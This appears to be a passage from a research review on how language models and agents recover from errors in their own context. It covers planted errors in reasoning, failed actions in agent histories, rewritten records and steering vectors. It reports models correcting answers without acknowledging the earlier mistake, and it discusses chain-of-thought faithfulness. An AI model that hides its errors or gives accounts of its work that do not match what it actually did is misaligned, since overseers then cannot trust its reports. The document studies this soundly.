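Serval's runs also show that an error rate can rise without earlier errors causing it. Mistakes about duplicates became more common after step 200, partly because the model had to remember more codes over longer gaps. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind in the record, the rate of these mistakes still rose, from 0.11% to 1.3% on the Mac and from 0.08% to 1.2% on the Nvidia machine. The later figures are based on only five errors on each machine.

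These results come from one small, compressed model on an artificial task in French, and counting by one is much easier than the sums Sinha and colleagues used.

### Failed actions in an agent's history

An agent is a model that acts in an environment, such as a website or a simulated house, and reads the results before it acts again. To see whether self-conditioning occurs in agents, Sinha and colleagues examined failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They looked for agents that kept repeating a mistake or misjudged their progress because of their own earlier output. They estimate that this happened in about 48% of failures in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (questions for a general assistant).

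These judgements cover only failed runs. An agent may repeat a useless search because the earlier searches are in its record, or because it has no better idea, and the annotations cannot show which. *Error accumulation* in agents also often means that later steps reuse an earlier error as if it were correct. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) uses the term this way for cases such as a missing filter or a wrong ID.

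In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) paused ALFWorld runs a quarter or half of the way through and inserted one to three failed actions with their error messages. The simulation rejects such actions, so they change nothing in the house and give later steps no wrong result to build on. The comparison runs received the same number of neutral turns, matched for length. In both cases, the agent continued from the same situation with the same number of actions left.

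| Inserted turns | Failed actions, at a quarter | Neutral turns, at a quarter | Failed actions, halfway | Neutral turns, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −4.3 | −2.3 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −8.8 | −5.9 |

Inserting failed actions into the record lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than inserting neutral turns. With three inserted turns, neutral text caused about two-thirds as much loss as failed actions did. The extra loss from failed actions did not grow steadily with their number.

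This is better evidence than the annotated failures that the errors themselves do harm, and it rules out harm passed on through the environment. It also suggests that the effect is modest. In ordinary runs, Qwen3-8B succeeded 40.1% of the time when it made no failed actions and 6.7% of the time when failures made up at least 40% of the record. Hard tasks probably explain much of that gap, though the worst runs may also have contained more failures than Wang and colleagues inserted. They measured success at the whole task, which doesn't show whether the agent made more invalid moves afterwards or just planned worse.

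### Checking, shortening and rewriting the record

Sinha and colleagues tested two ways to reduce any harm from errors in the record: having models check their answers and showing them less of the record. For the checks, they told models to verify the previous total at every turn and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. With Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step, accuracy rose at first. But the checks used so many words that the models ran out of context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Qwen3's thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

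Shortening the record worked better. Gemma3-12B's performance improved when it could see only the most recent turns, and smaller windows helped more. This task suits the method because the new total depends only on the last total and the new word. But a shorter window removes length as well as errors, so the improvement can't be attributed specifically to reduced self-conditioning. Testing the same windows on error-free records would show how much of the benefit comes from length alone. A window also can't remove an error in the last total, because the model needs that total to calculate the next one.

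Wang and colleagues found the same mixture of effects when they deleted failed actions from existing runs. Removing the latest one raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and removing the latest two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. Deletion also shortens the record, and the two results come from different sets of runs, so the larger gain doesn't mean that the second deletion helped more than the first.

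When a task depends on distant information, a system can replace the old record with a summary. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) takes this approach, on the hypothesis that a model that fails in a long context can still reason reliably in a short one. A summary can leave out failed attempts, but if it contains a wrong total, the model will continue from that total.

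Adding a correction does not reliably fix an error. In one of Serval's experiments with irrelevant text, the model received a single exact reminder just after its first counting error. Fifteen runs had such an error. In five of them the count was never right again, and in one it was right only briefly. In four it recovered for at least five steps but later failed again, and in another four it stayed right to the end. The remaining run ended too soon to judge.

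An agent can do worse with a clean record than with one that shows its mistakes. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze 319 runs in which an agent had stored a wrong value while filling in a grid. They edited the record, left the stored value wrong, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue the task. The score is the share of the next two or three unfinished entries, usually including the wrong one, that were right at the end.

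| Record | Entries right at the end |
|---|---|
| Original | 50.1% |
| Original, with a neutral note | 50.6% |
| Original, with a note that identifies the mistake and gives the correct value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten to show the agent storing the correct value | 43.7% |

The rewritten record contains the correct value and no visible mistake, yet the models did worse with it than with the original. One likely reason is that the rewriting makes an entry look finished when it still needs repair. But about two-thirds of the decline was on other entries, and Pakhomov and colleagues cannot explain that part. The truthful note helped most, partly because it included an answer that might not be available in a real system.

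A second experiment changed the message that reports whether a database update had worked. A false report of success reduced task success from 45% to 28%, and a false report of failure reduced it from 49% to 38%. An agent needs an accurate record when its actions have lasting effects, so hiding past mistakes is safe only if someone has also undone them. This problem could not arise in the running-sum task, which has no state outside the conversation.

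### Frontier models in 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the test with rewritten running sums on the strongest models of late 2026. In a fairly recent related experiment, Nam and colleagues put a wrong answer into the assistant's earlier turns and asked the same question again. Across Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, planted mistakes reduced performance by up to 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. In smaller models, the harm grew as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Because the question did not change, a model that gave the planted answer again was repeating an old mistake, whereas reinforcement would mean more mistakes on different questions.

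Pakhomov and colleagues tested newer models, but they measured how an edited record affects the rest of a task, not whether an earlier mistake makes new ones more likely. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 succeeded in 80.5% of ALFWorld runs without failed actions and 33.3% of runs with them, but this comparison doesn't control for difficulty. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a test of building working 3D scenes in code, has the same limitation. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences, but longer sequences are also harder and fill more of the context.

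Models can now complete very long tasks. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could correctly add up 2,176 dictionary values in a single turn at least 80% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation organisation METR report rapid gains in public models' abilities relevant to AI research. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Errors evidently do not ruin every long output, but neither test measures whether models reinforce their errors, because a model may finish a long task by recovering well from mistakes or by rarely making any.

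## Errors planted in a chain of thought

In the running-sum task, models replied with only a number, so they had little chance to detect a mistake. A chain of thought gives them more chances, because they can recheck a step, switch to another method or give an answer that departs from their reasoning. To test how often models recover from a mistake, researchers plant one in the reasoning, let the model continue and score its final answer.

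Lanham and colleagues (2023) used this design in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to test whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes. They took a chain of thought from a model and replaced one sentence with a mistaken version of at most 30 tokens. The model then rewrote the rest of the chain from that point and gave an answer. In their example, the planted sentence gives 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 as 100 instead of 120, and the model answers 100.

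Lanham and colleagues took a changed answer as evidence that the model was using its reasoning, and an unchanged one as evidence that it had settled on its answer regardless of the reasoning. They found that models relied heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others, and that larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most tasks. Studies of self-correction count the same unchanged answer as a success. An unchanged answer alone doesn't show whether the model noticed the mistake or never used the reasoning, so Jia and Mu sort the continuations by type.

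Wrong answers are also ambiguous, because the error may be inherited from the planted step or new. In one of Jia and Mu's examples, the planted step starts from the premises that A is left of B and B is left of C, but concludes that A is right of C. Gemma-2-9B continued with the order C, A, B. This order agrees with the false conclusion, so the error looks inherited, but it also puts B to the right of C, which contradicts a premise in the same step. Most of the studies below score only final answers, so they measure how often models recover, not whether a planted error leads to new ones.

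Experiments that plant errors also need a baseline. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compare a model's accuracy on the same questions with and without an unhelpful thought prefilled in its reasoning. A model that always recovered would be at least as accurate with the planted thought as without it.

### Starting from a failed attempt

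Experimenters can also reuse the beginning of a failed attempt instead of writing a mistake themselves. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) did this with QwQ-32B and several smaller Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. For each model, the researchers chose ten AIME problems that it solved on some attempts but not others. They kept the first 15% of one failed attempt at each problem and had the model continue from there 16 times. Accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points lower than when the model started from scratch. The paper calls this the "prefix dominance trap".

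Some loss is inevitable in this design, even if the beginning contains no false statement. Suppose a model solves a problem in half of its attempts. Half of the attempts begin with a method that succeeds 70% of the time, and the other half begin with one that succeeds 30% of the time. Of the attempts that fail, 70% use the weaker method. Continuing from the beginning of a failed attempt therefore succeeds 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 70% = 42% of the time, 8 percentage points less than starting over. Continuing from the beginning of a successful attempt succeeds 58% of the time. The loss shows how much the outcome depends on the beginning, whether because of an error or the choice of method.

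In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had R1-1.5B continue from the beginnings of failed and successful attempts at 131 questions from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model's accuracy was 50.3% without a prefix. Starting from the first 30% of a failed attempt lowered it by 12 points, to 38.3%, and keeping more of the failed attempt lowered it further. Starting from the first 30% of a successful attempt raised it by 20 points, to 70.3%.

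By comparison, a loss of 20 points after only 15% of an attempt is large. But it comes from only ten problems per model, and sampling 16 continuations from each beginning doesn't make up for the small number of problems. In the same paper, R1-14B's loss shrank from 19.9 points to 7.8 when attempts running in parallel regularly exchanged short summaries of their progress. Models can evidently abandon a bad line of reasoning when their context contains an alternative.

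### A wrong first step

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, examined the first step more closely, using R1-7B and Qwen3-8B on AIME problems. They counted everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, and judged it by ending the reasoning there and asking for an answer. For R1-7B, final accuracy was on average 40% lower when the first step led to a wrong answer. This is only a correlation, and although they divided the problems into three levels of difficulty, problems within a level still differ. A first step can also lead to a wrong answer because it is unfinished rather than mistaken.

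In a controlled version, they took a correct worked solution from the model, removed the sentences that announced the answer, and used the rest as the first step. They compared this text with a copy in which they changed the answer's value by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. Both texts ended with "Alternatively", and the model continued from there.

| Model | Accuracy after correct solution | Accuracy after altered solution | Tokens written after altered solution |
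|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% | 1,120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% | 8,087 |

These gaps of 66 and 34 points overstate the harm, because the correct version almost reveals the answer. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* reports that R1-7B normally solves 51% of AIME 2024 problems and 38% of AIME 2025 problems. The comparison is rough, because those rates include any problems for which the model had no correct solution to alter, but it suggests that much of the 66-point gap comes from the help the correct solution gives. Qwen3-8B wrote about seven times as much as R1-7B after the altered solution and was right more often, perhaps because it rechecked more of the work.

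Liao and colleagues also built a benchmark, LaBoR, that pairs 53 competition problems with wrong first steps written by R1-7B. It compares a model's accuracy when given the wrong step with its accuracy when given only the question. Most of the eight open models they tested lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points, or about two to six answers out of 53, but the largest, Qwen3-235B, lost nothing. The researchers kept only first steps from which both R1-7B and R1-14B failed to recover, so typical wrong first steps might do less harm. On the other hand, even the best model solved only 47.2% of the problems, which limits how much accuracy a model could lose.

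The benchmark leaves out the strongest closed models because their interfaces generally didn't let researchers put text inside the model's reasoning. Putting the wrong step in the user's message instead would be a different test, since the model may treat it as part of the question.

### Thinking traps

*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a model tries to correct itself and fails, which *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* doesn't show. It covers 484 failed attempts at hard mathematics problems by four reasoning models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. It defines a thinking trap as an early wrong commitment, such as a false assumption or an unjustified simplification, that later checks and alternative attempts fail to undo. Minor arithmetic slips don't count. A language model with access to the correct answers labelled the traps,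 and two people who checked 100 of its labels agreed with 93% of them.

By this definition, 89% of the failures were traps. The share fell from 93% for the smallest model to 80% for the largest. In 44% of cases, the commitment came in the first fifth of the reasoning. But these figures leave out cases where a model makes a wrong assumption, notices it and solves the problem, so 89% is not the chance that a wrong commitment will trap a model.

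Chen and colleagues also cut off failed attempts at different points and had the models continue from there. The table shows how often the models then reached the correct answer.

| Model | Cut just before the wrong commitment | Cut at a later attempt to check or repair it | Cut at a random point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| R1-8B | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

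Removing the commitment raised the 20-billion-parameter model's success rate from 6.7% to 17.5%. But all three models still failed more than 80% of the time, so much of the failure must come from the difficulty of the problems. Cutting earlier also removes more of an attempt known to have failed, which should help wherever the error is. Cutting equally early without regard to the commitment would separate this effect from the effect of removing the commitment. The random cuts don't do this, because most of them would have fallen much later.

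The researchers turned the idea into an automatic method that predicts where a trap begins and restarts from there. It raised average accuracy on five benchmarks by 1.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, but lowered it by 1.4 points for the largest, which is usually on the right path and so has less to gain from restarting.

### Early errors and late errors

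Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* that early errors do less harm than later ones, contrary to what the evidence above suggests. They planted single errors in correct solutions to school-level word problems from GSM8K and had Qwen2.5-7B continue. The errors were either numeric, slightly changing a value, or symbolic, replacing an operation with its inverse, such as plus with minus.

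| Steps in solution | Step with error | Type of error | Loss in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | Numeric | 14.6 points |
| 4 | 3 | Numeric | 29.6 points |
| 4 | 4 | Numeric | 51.7 points |
| 3 | 2 | Symbolic | 17.9 points |
| 3 | 3 | Symbolic | 56.8 points |
| 2 | 2 | Symbolic | 44.0 points |

Zhang, Wu and colleagues suggest that a model becomes more committed to its reasoning as it goes on. A simpler explanation, which fits the last three rows, is that a later error leaves less text in which to correct it. A symbolic error in step 2 lowered the score by 18 points when another step followed, but by 44 points when step 2 was the last. The error was in the same position in both rows and the remaining length differed, although the problems differed too. In one of the paper's examples about a baker, the model wrote that 120 / 4 is 25, corrected this in the next step and got the right total.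 When the error was in the last sum, 90 + 30 = 115, the model gave the wrong total as its answer.

The type of error probably matters as well. An arithmetic error like "120 / 4 = 25" can be checked from the line itself, but a false assumption about a competition problem may produce consistent results for pages. The tasks also differ in length, with a few short steps in a GSM8K solution and up to thousands of tokens in an AIME attempt. Finally, the studies of failed attempts keep a growing amount of flawed text instead of planting one error at different positions, which both adds errors and leaves less room to recover.

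An appendix to the same paper also casts doubt on the late-error result. It reports nearly equal losses of 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points for numeric errors at steps 2, 3 and 4, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. A better test would plant the same error early or late in the same solution and give the model equal room to check its work afterwards.

### Right answers after wrong reasoning

After a reasoning model finishes its reasoning, it writes a separate answer for the user, which gives it one more chance to recover from an error. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found that R1 models often recover at this stage. They had GPT-5 write the start of a solution to each problem, stopping just after an arithmetic error. They then put this text at the beginning of the R1 model's reasoning and let the model continue.

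In the paper's main example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted text gives 3 + 4 as 6. R1-32B continued from there, found that 10 eggs were left and concluded that Janet makes $20. In its answer to the user, it then worked through the problem again, with 3 + 4 = 7 and 9 eggs left, and gave the correct total of $18 without mentioning the earlier mistake.

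On GSM8K, the three R1 models gave a correct answer after wrong reasoning in 55% to 77% of cases and corrected the error within the reasoning in less than 6%. On MATH500, they gave a correct answer after wrong reasoning in 41% to 58% of cases. Qwen3-4B's reasoning, by contrast, reached the right result in 43% of GSM8K cases and 82% of MATH500 cases. It gave a correct answer after wrong reasoning in another 20% of GSM8K cases. The paper reports the corresponding MATH500 figure as 10.8% in one place and 5.8% in another.

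Phan and colleagues call this "hidden self-correction". In the example, the correction is hidden because the text contains no acknowledgement of the mistake. The answer includes the full correct sum, 3 + 4 = 7, so the model may have solved the problem again without detecting an error in its reasoning. The $20 in the reasoning is an inherited error, and the answer shows that a wrong value can stay in the text without determining what comes later.

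### Memory, rereading and starting again

GSM8K is public, so the models might have memorised its answers. To test this, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the problems with new names, settings and numbers. The R1 models still gave correct answers after wrong reasoning in 69% to 72% of cases, and Qwen3-4B did in 49%, so memorisation can't account for the effect.

Other variants test whether the models ignored their reasoning. The table shows how often the models answered GSM8K problems correctly after wrong reasoning.

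| Model | Standard test | Reasoning stops at the error | "Wait" added after the error | Question removed | Answer begins "Based on my thinking above," |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 80.5% | 3.0% | 12.1% | 12.2% |
| R1-8B | 55.1% | 67.3% | 21.8% | 41.4% | 31.6% |
| R1-14B | 77.4% | 77.6% | 31.5% | 62.0% | 55.3% |
| R1-32B | 74.0% | 80.1% | 30.3% | 66.8% | 62.6% |

According to Phan and colleagues, the rates after "Wait" are low because the word prompts models to correct the error within the reasoning, and the table doesn't count those corrections. The low rates therefore don't indicate worse recovery. When the reasoning stops at the error, Qwen3-4B has no chance to correct it there, so it does so in the answer instead.

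Without the question, a model must use at least some of its earlier reasoning to solve the problem. But in the published example, that reasoning still includes the 3 eggs Janet eats and the 4 more she uses, the subtraction from 16 and the multiplication by $2. The model can redo the arithmetic from these without detecting that any result was wrong. A stricter test would also remove the original numbers and leave only the wrong results, but the model might then be unable to recover.

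The last column suggests that the models recover partly by starting again. When the answer had to refer to the reasoning, recovery rates fell by 11 to 24 points for the R1 models. On MATH500, the rate fell from 58% to 33% for R1-14B and from 54% to 32% for R1-32B. Recovery was still common, so the models don't depend entirely on starting again.

### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues then looked for a sign of error detection in the models' internal states. They compared two runs on each of 1,000 training questions. In one, the model reasoned correctly and gave the right answer. In the other, its reasoning contained a planted error and ended wrong, but the answer was still right. For each run, they averaged the residual stream h over the tokens of the answer. The critique vector at a given layer is the average difference between the runs:

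v = average of (h after wrong reasoning − h after correct reasoning)

A simple classifier could tell the two kinds of run apart almost perfectly. But one kind always follows a planted error, so the classifier might be detecting flawed reasoning in the context, or GPT-5's style, rather than recovery. Phan and colleagues checked this by applying it to runs in which the model did *not* recover. If the classifier detected only flawed reasoning, it should label nearly all of these runs as recovered, and if it detected only recovery, almost none. It labelled 64% to 68% as recovered. The researchers describe this as close to chance, but it suggests that the classifier responds partly to the flawed reasoning.

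They also trained a new classifier to separate recovered from unrecovered runs, all of which contained planted errors. Given one GSM8K run of each kind, it ranks the recovered one higher 89% to 99% of the time. This is better evidence that recovery has its own internal signature. However, the averages cover the whole answer, and a recovered answer contains different numbers that contradict the reasoning. The signature could therefore reflect a correction the model has already written, rather than the process that led to it.

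Steering tests whether the vector affects behaviour. During generation, Phan and colleagues added a multiple of it to the residual stream at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

Steering with α = 1 raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, while α = −1 lowered it to just above 50%. The effect was smaller when models had to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. Positive steering raised accuracy on that task by 1.8 to 2.5 points, and negative steering lowered it by 1.5 to 4.2 points. For comparison, steering with the vector that represents the word "wrong" at the model's input had no consistent effect.

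The vector therefore influences recovery, but it may represent something broader than error detection. The words most associated with it include "Wait", "however" and "Nope", and positive steering sometimes led Qwen3-4B to report errors in correct solutions. A model that misses many errors can improve by flagging more steps as wrong, even if it gets no better at telling right steps from wrong ones. On ordinary MATH500 problems, where most reasoning is already correct, positive steering changed accuracy by −0.2 to +1.4 points.

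### Planted errors and natural ones

The same models rarely recovered in this way from their own mistakes. The table gives Phan and colleagues' results for GSM8K without planted errors. The last column shows how often the answer was correct when the reasoning ended wrong.

| Model | Wrong reasoning, wrong answer | Wrong reasoning, correct answer | Share of wrong reasoning followed by a correct answer |
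|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.9% | 0.2% | 5% |
| R1-8B | 15.6% | 1.9% | 11% |
| R1-14B | 6.8% | 0.5% | 7% |
| R1-32B | 5.0% | 0.5% | 9% |

When R1-8B's own reasoning ended wrong, it recovered on 11% of questions, far below the 55% for planted errors. The paper gives the rate as 1.9% because it counts recoveries as a share of all questions, and the reasoning ended wrong on only 17.5% of them. Phan and colleagues conclude that models don't use their critique ability unless someone plants an error.

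Question difficulty could also explain the difference in recovery rates. GPT-5 planted errors in the reasoning for all the questions, including the roughly 82.5% that R1-8B normally gets right, while natural errors occur only on the harder remainder. Suppose R1-8B recovers from a planted error 64% of the time on questions it normally gets right and 11% of the time on the others. Its overall rate would be 0.825 × 64% + 0.175 × 11%, or about 55%, which matches the observed rate for planted errors. The difference could therefore appear even if the model recovered equally often from planted and natural errors on hard questions.

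The planted errors also differ in kind from the model's own. They are arithmetic slips, which a second calculation will usually fix, whereas a model that has misread the question may well misread it again when it writes the answer. Planting arithmetic slips only in questions that the model normally gets wrong could separate these explanations. The next section discusses the remaining difference, which is that GPT-5 wrote the planted errors and the model wrote its own.

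The 11% also excludes every mistake that the model corrected before its reasoning ended, because the reasoning then counts as correct. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) looked for failures within the reasoning and measured how often the final answer was still right. On MATH-500, reasoning models recovered from 40.8% of their detected failures, while ordinary instruction-following models recovered from 17.8%. On LogiQA2, a logic test, the ordinary models recovered more often. This fits the earlier finding that many wrong steps in reasoning go unused, and suggests natural recovery mostly happens before the model begins its answer.

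### Training models to recover

All these models are transformers that cannot delete what they have written. If that alone explained their poor recovery from errors, further training would make little difference. Kim and colleagues tested this with R1-1.5B. They took 2,147 problems that the model solved in at least 121 of 128 attempts and found a failed attempt at each. They kept enough of the start of each failed attempt to bring the model's chance of success close to 50% when it continued from there, then used reinforcement learning to reward continuations that reached the correct answer. In a simpler version, they always kept the first half.

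The next table compares these models with two trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, one on the same easy problems and the other on an equal number of harder ones. All were tested on the 131 MATH500 questions.

| Training | No prefix | After 30% of a failed attempt | After 30% of a successful attempt | Gap between the two prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% | 32.0 points |
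| Easy problems | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% | 29.6 points |
| Harder problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% | 36.0 points |
| Failed prefixes, chosen length | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% | 18.6 points |
| Failed prefixes, half kept | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% | 15.6 points |

Training on failed prefixes reduced the drop in accuracy after a failed prefix from 12.0 points to 6.5 or 3.3. It also reduced the gain from a good prefix, from 20.0 points to about 12. The models had learned to depend less on the prefix, so the smaller drop doesn't prove that they got better at detecting errors. Ordinary training on harder problems raised accuracy without a prefix about as much as training on failed prefixes did, but it made the models more dependent on the prefix. Solving problems and recovering from a bad start are therefore partly separate skills.

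Each model continued from its own failed attempts, so the prefixes weren't identical. The results also come from one small model and one subject. But the architecture was the same throughout, and training alone halved the influence of an attempt's beginning, so the architecture by itself evidently doesn't determine how well a model recovers.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, put the errors in the training data instead. They identified six common types of error in a small model's reasoning, such as a miscalculation or a missing step. They added these errors to worked GSM8K solutions and carried the consequences through to later steps. Then they trained copies of OLMo-2-1B on these solutions, varying the type and position of the errors and the share of solutions affected.

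Each copy had two attempts at a problem, which counted as solved if either was right. Accuracy was 43.6% after training on correct solutions and averaged 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. Reinforcement learning on the original problems, with a reward for correct answers, then brought accuracy to about 60% whatever the share of corrupted solutions. The worst result was 1.8 points below that of the copy first trained on correct solutions.

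Learning to imitate bad reasoning therefore didn't cause lasting damage in this small model. But the experiment doesn't show whether reinforcement learning helped the model recover from an error within a single answer, because the model could have reached 60% just by making fewer errors. Testing this would require planting the same errors in its reasoning before and after reinforcement learning.

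## The same error attributed to the model or to someone else

R1 models often recovered from arithmetic slips that GPT-5 wrote but that appeared in the models' own turn. Whether a model corrects an error could depend on who wrote it or on whose turn it appears in. The turn is easier to vary, because an experimenter can move the same words from the model's turn to a user's message.

### A paired test

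*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) uses pairs of prompts with the same question and the same error. In one version, the error is prefilled in the model's own turn, and the model continues from it (an internal error). In the other, the error follows the question in the user's message, and the model replies in a new turn (an external error). In one example, the question is 1 + 1 and the answer given is 3. The model stopped without comment when the 3 was in its own turn, but when the 3 was in the user's message, it replied that the answer was wrong and should be 2.

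The *self-correction blind spot* compares how often a model reaches the right final answer in the two versions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after internal errors / accuracy after external errors)

The blind spot is 0 if the model recovers equally often from internal and external errors, and 1 if it recovers only from external ones. On one set of problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer after 65.2% of external errors and 1.9% of internal ones, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97.1%.

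Tsui used three sets of errors. SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as the sum above. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 solutions to GSM8K problems, in which GPT-4.1 introduced a mistake. PRM800K-SC has 448 solutions to harder problems, with mistakes that language models actually made. Tsui tested 14 open models without a reasoning stage, including four Qwen3 models with thinking switched off, and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. The table shows their average accuracy, including when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the internal error.

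| Set | External error | Internal error | Internal error, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The models could evidently correct many errors they left uncorrected in their own turn, so missing knowledge can't explain the gap. Two closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had smaller but still substantial blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

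The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be large even when the gap in accuracy is small. Llama-3.1-8B's blind spot was 88.9% on PRM800K-SC and 97.1% on GSM8K-SC, which has easier problems. But the accuracy gap was 16 percentage points on PRM800K-SC (18.1% against 2.0%) and 63 points on GSM8K-SC.

The models also varied widely around the average. On the trivial questions, five of the 14 models corrected more than 80% of internal errors, while four corrected fewer than 6%. Arithmetic ability is unlikely to explain the difference, since all of these models can add 1 and 1. They may differ in how readily they end a turn. After "The answer is 3." the model's turn looks complete, so it can stop there, whereas it always replies to a user's message that contains an error.

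The effect of "Wait" fits this explanation. The word reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average without any training. It makes the model continue its answer instead of ending it, and in ordinary writing people usually use it before reconsidering something. "But" and "However" also helped, though less, raising accuracy on GSM8K-SC to about 60%. As with the critique vector, some of the gain may come from the model doubting more answers, whether right or wrong. This benchmark can't rule that out because every answer in it is wrong.

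### A direction for the conversational role

Tsui also looked for the difference between the two versions inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each pair, Tsui recorded the residual stream h at the last token of the error and averaged the differences:

d = average of (h for internal error − h for external error)

Tsui calls d the *conversational-role direction*. From the middle layers onwards, the directions from the three sets were far more similar than expected by chance, although the errors were quite different.

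In the steering test, Tsui subtracted a multiple of d from the residual stream at layer 13 while the model processed an internal error. This moves the model's state towards the one it has when a user makes the error. Both d and the results below come from GSM8K-SC.

| Model | Internal error, no steering | 3d subtracted | 5d subtracted | Random direction, same size as 5d | External error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
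| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 25.8% | 31.4% | 2.8% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.0% | 31.4% | 60.8% | 19.2% | 89.5% |

The random direction did almost nothing, so the improvement didn't come from merely disturbing the model. Adding 3d instead of subtracting it reduced Llama's accuracy to zero. The same direction also helped on the other two sets, except for Qwen on SCLI5, where the initial gap was small. Even the strongest steering closed only about half of the gap, and steering too far could reduce accuracy. On SCLI5, subtracting 3d raised Llama's accuracy to 48.6%, but subtracting 5d left it at only 27.3%.

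"Wait" barely moved the models' internal states along this direction, so it must work in another way. Tsui suggests that models learn in pretraining that such words come before a re-evaluation.

The steering results show that d affects correction, but what d represents is less clear. The last token of an external error comes at the end of a user's message, when a reply is due, whereas the last token of an internal error comes at a point where the model may have finished. The direction could therefore represent whose words these are, whether a reply comes next, or both. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't vary role and turn position independently, and limits the claim to conversational role rather than authorship. With the strongest steering, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens the assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if a user's message had just ended. This favours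 the view that d represents turn position.

### Holding the position fixed

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, came closer to separating the two. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's earlier reasoning and then asked the model, always in a new turn, to audit that reasoning and give a final answer. In some versions they first repeated the claim word for word in a user's message, a tool's output or a block of text labelled as the system's memory. They counted a correction only if the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

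Qwen2.5-72B did so on 16.7% of 30 mathematics problems when the claim wasn't repeated, and on 70.0% when the claim also appeared as a memory. Repetition alone doesn't explain the increase, because a second copy in the same position but still inside the model's reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points. Setting the claim apart with brackets or neutral tags, without a new role, raised the rate to between 33% and 40%. So up to 23 points of the 53-point increase could come from making the claim stand out, and the other 30 from the role label.

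In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one external label significantly increased explicit correction, with gains between 23 and 93 points. When Chen and colleagues instead gave Qwen a general warning that its previous thoughts might contain errors, its correction rate fell to 3.3%. They argue that a model can usually check a claim in its own reasoning but doesn't treat the claim as a separate object that it can name and reject.

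Final-answer accuracy hardly followed this pattern, because the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake, as the R1 models did in their hidden recoveries. Accuracy changed by at most 17 points in either direction, and none of the changes was significant, though with 30 problems per test, a moderate effect could have gone undetected. But Tsui's models lost 41 to 70 points of accuracy on average when the error was internal. A plausible reason is that Tsui's models could stop after an internal error, while the request for an audit made Chen and colleagues' models continue. If so, turn position accounts for much of the lost accuracy, and the role label mainly affects whether a model mentions the error.

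In the same study, however, a wrong claim planted in Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning reached the final answer about 83% of the time on mathematics problems the model could solve, compared with at most 3.3% when the same claim came from an external source. The gap also depended on the prompt. When the prompt told the model to treat its memory as true and not to verify it, the rate for claims in memory rose from 3.3% to 70%.

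### Answers the model really gave

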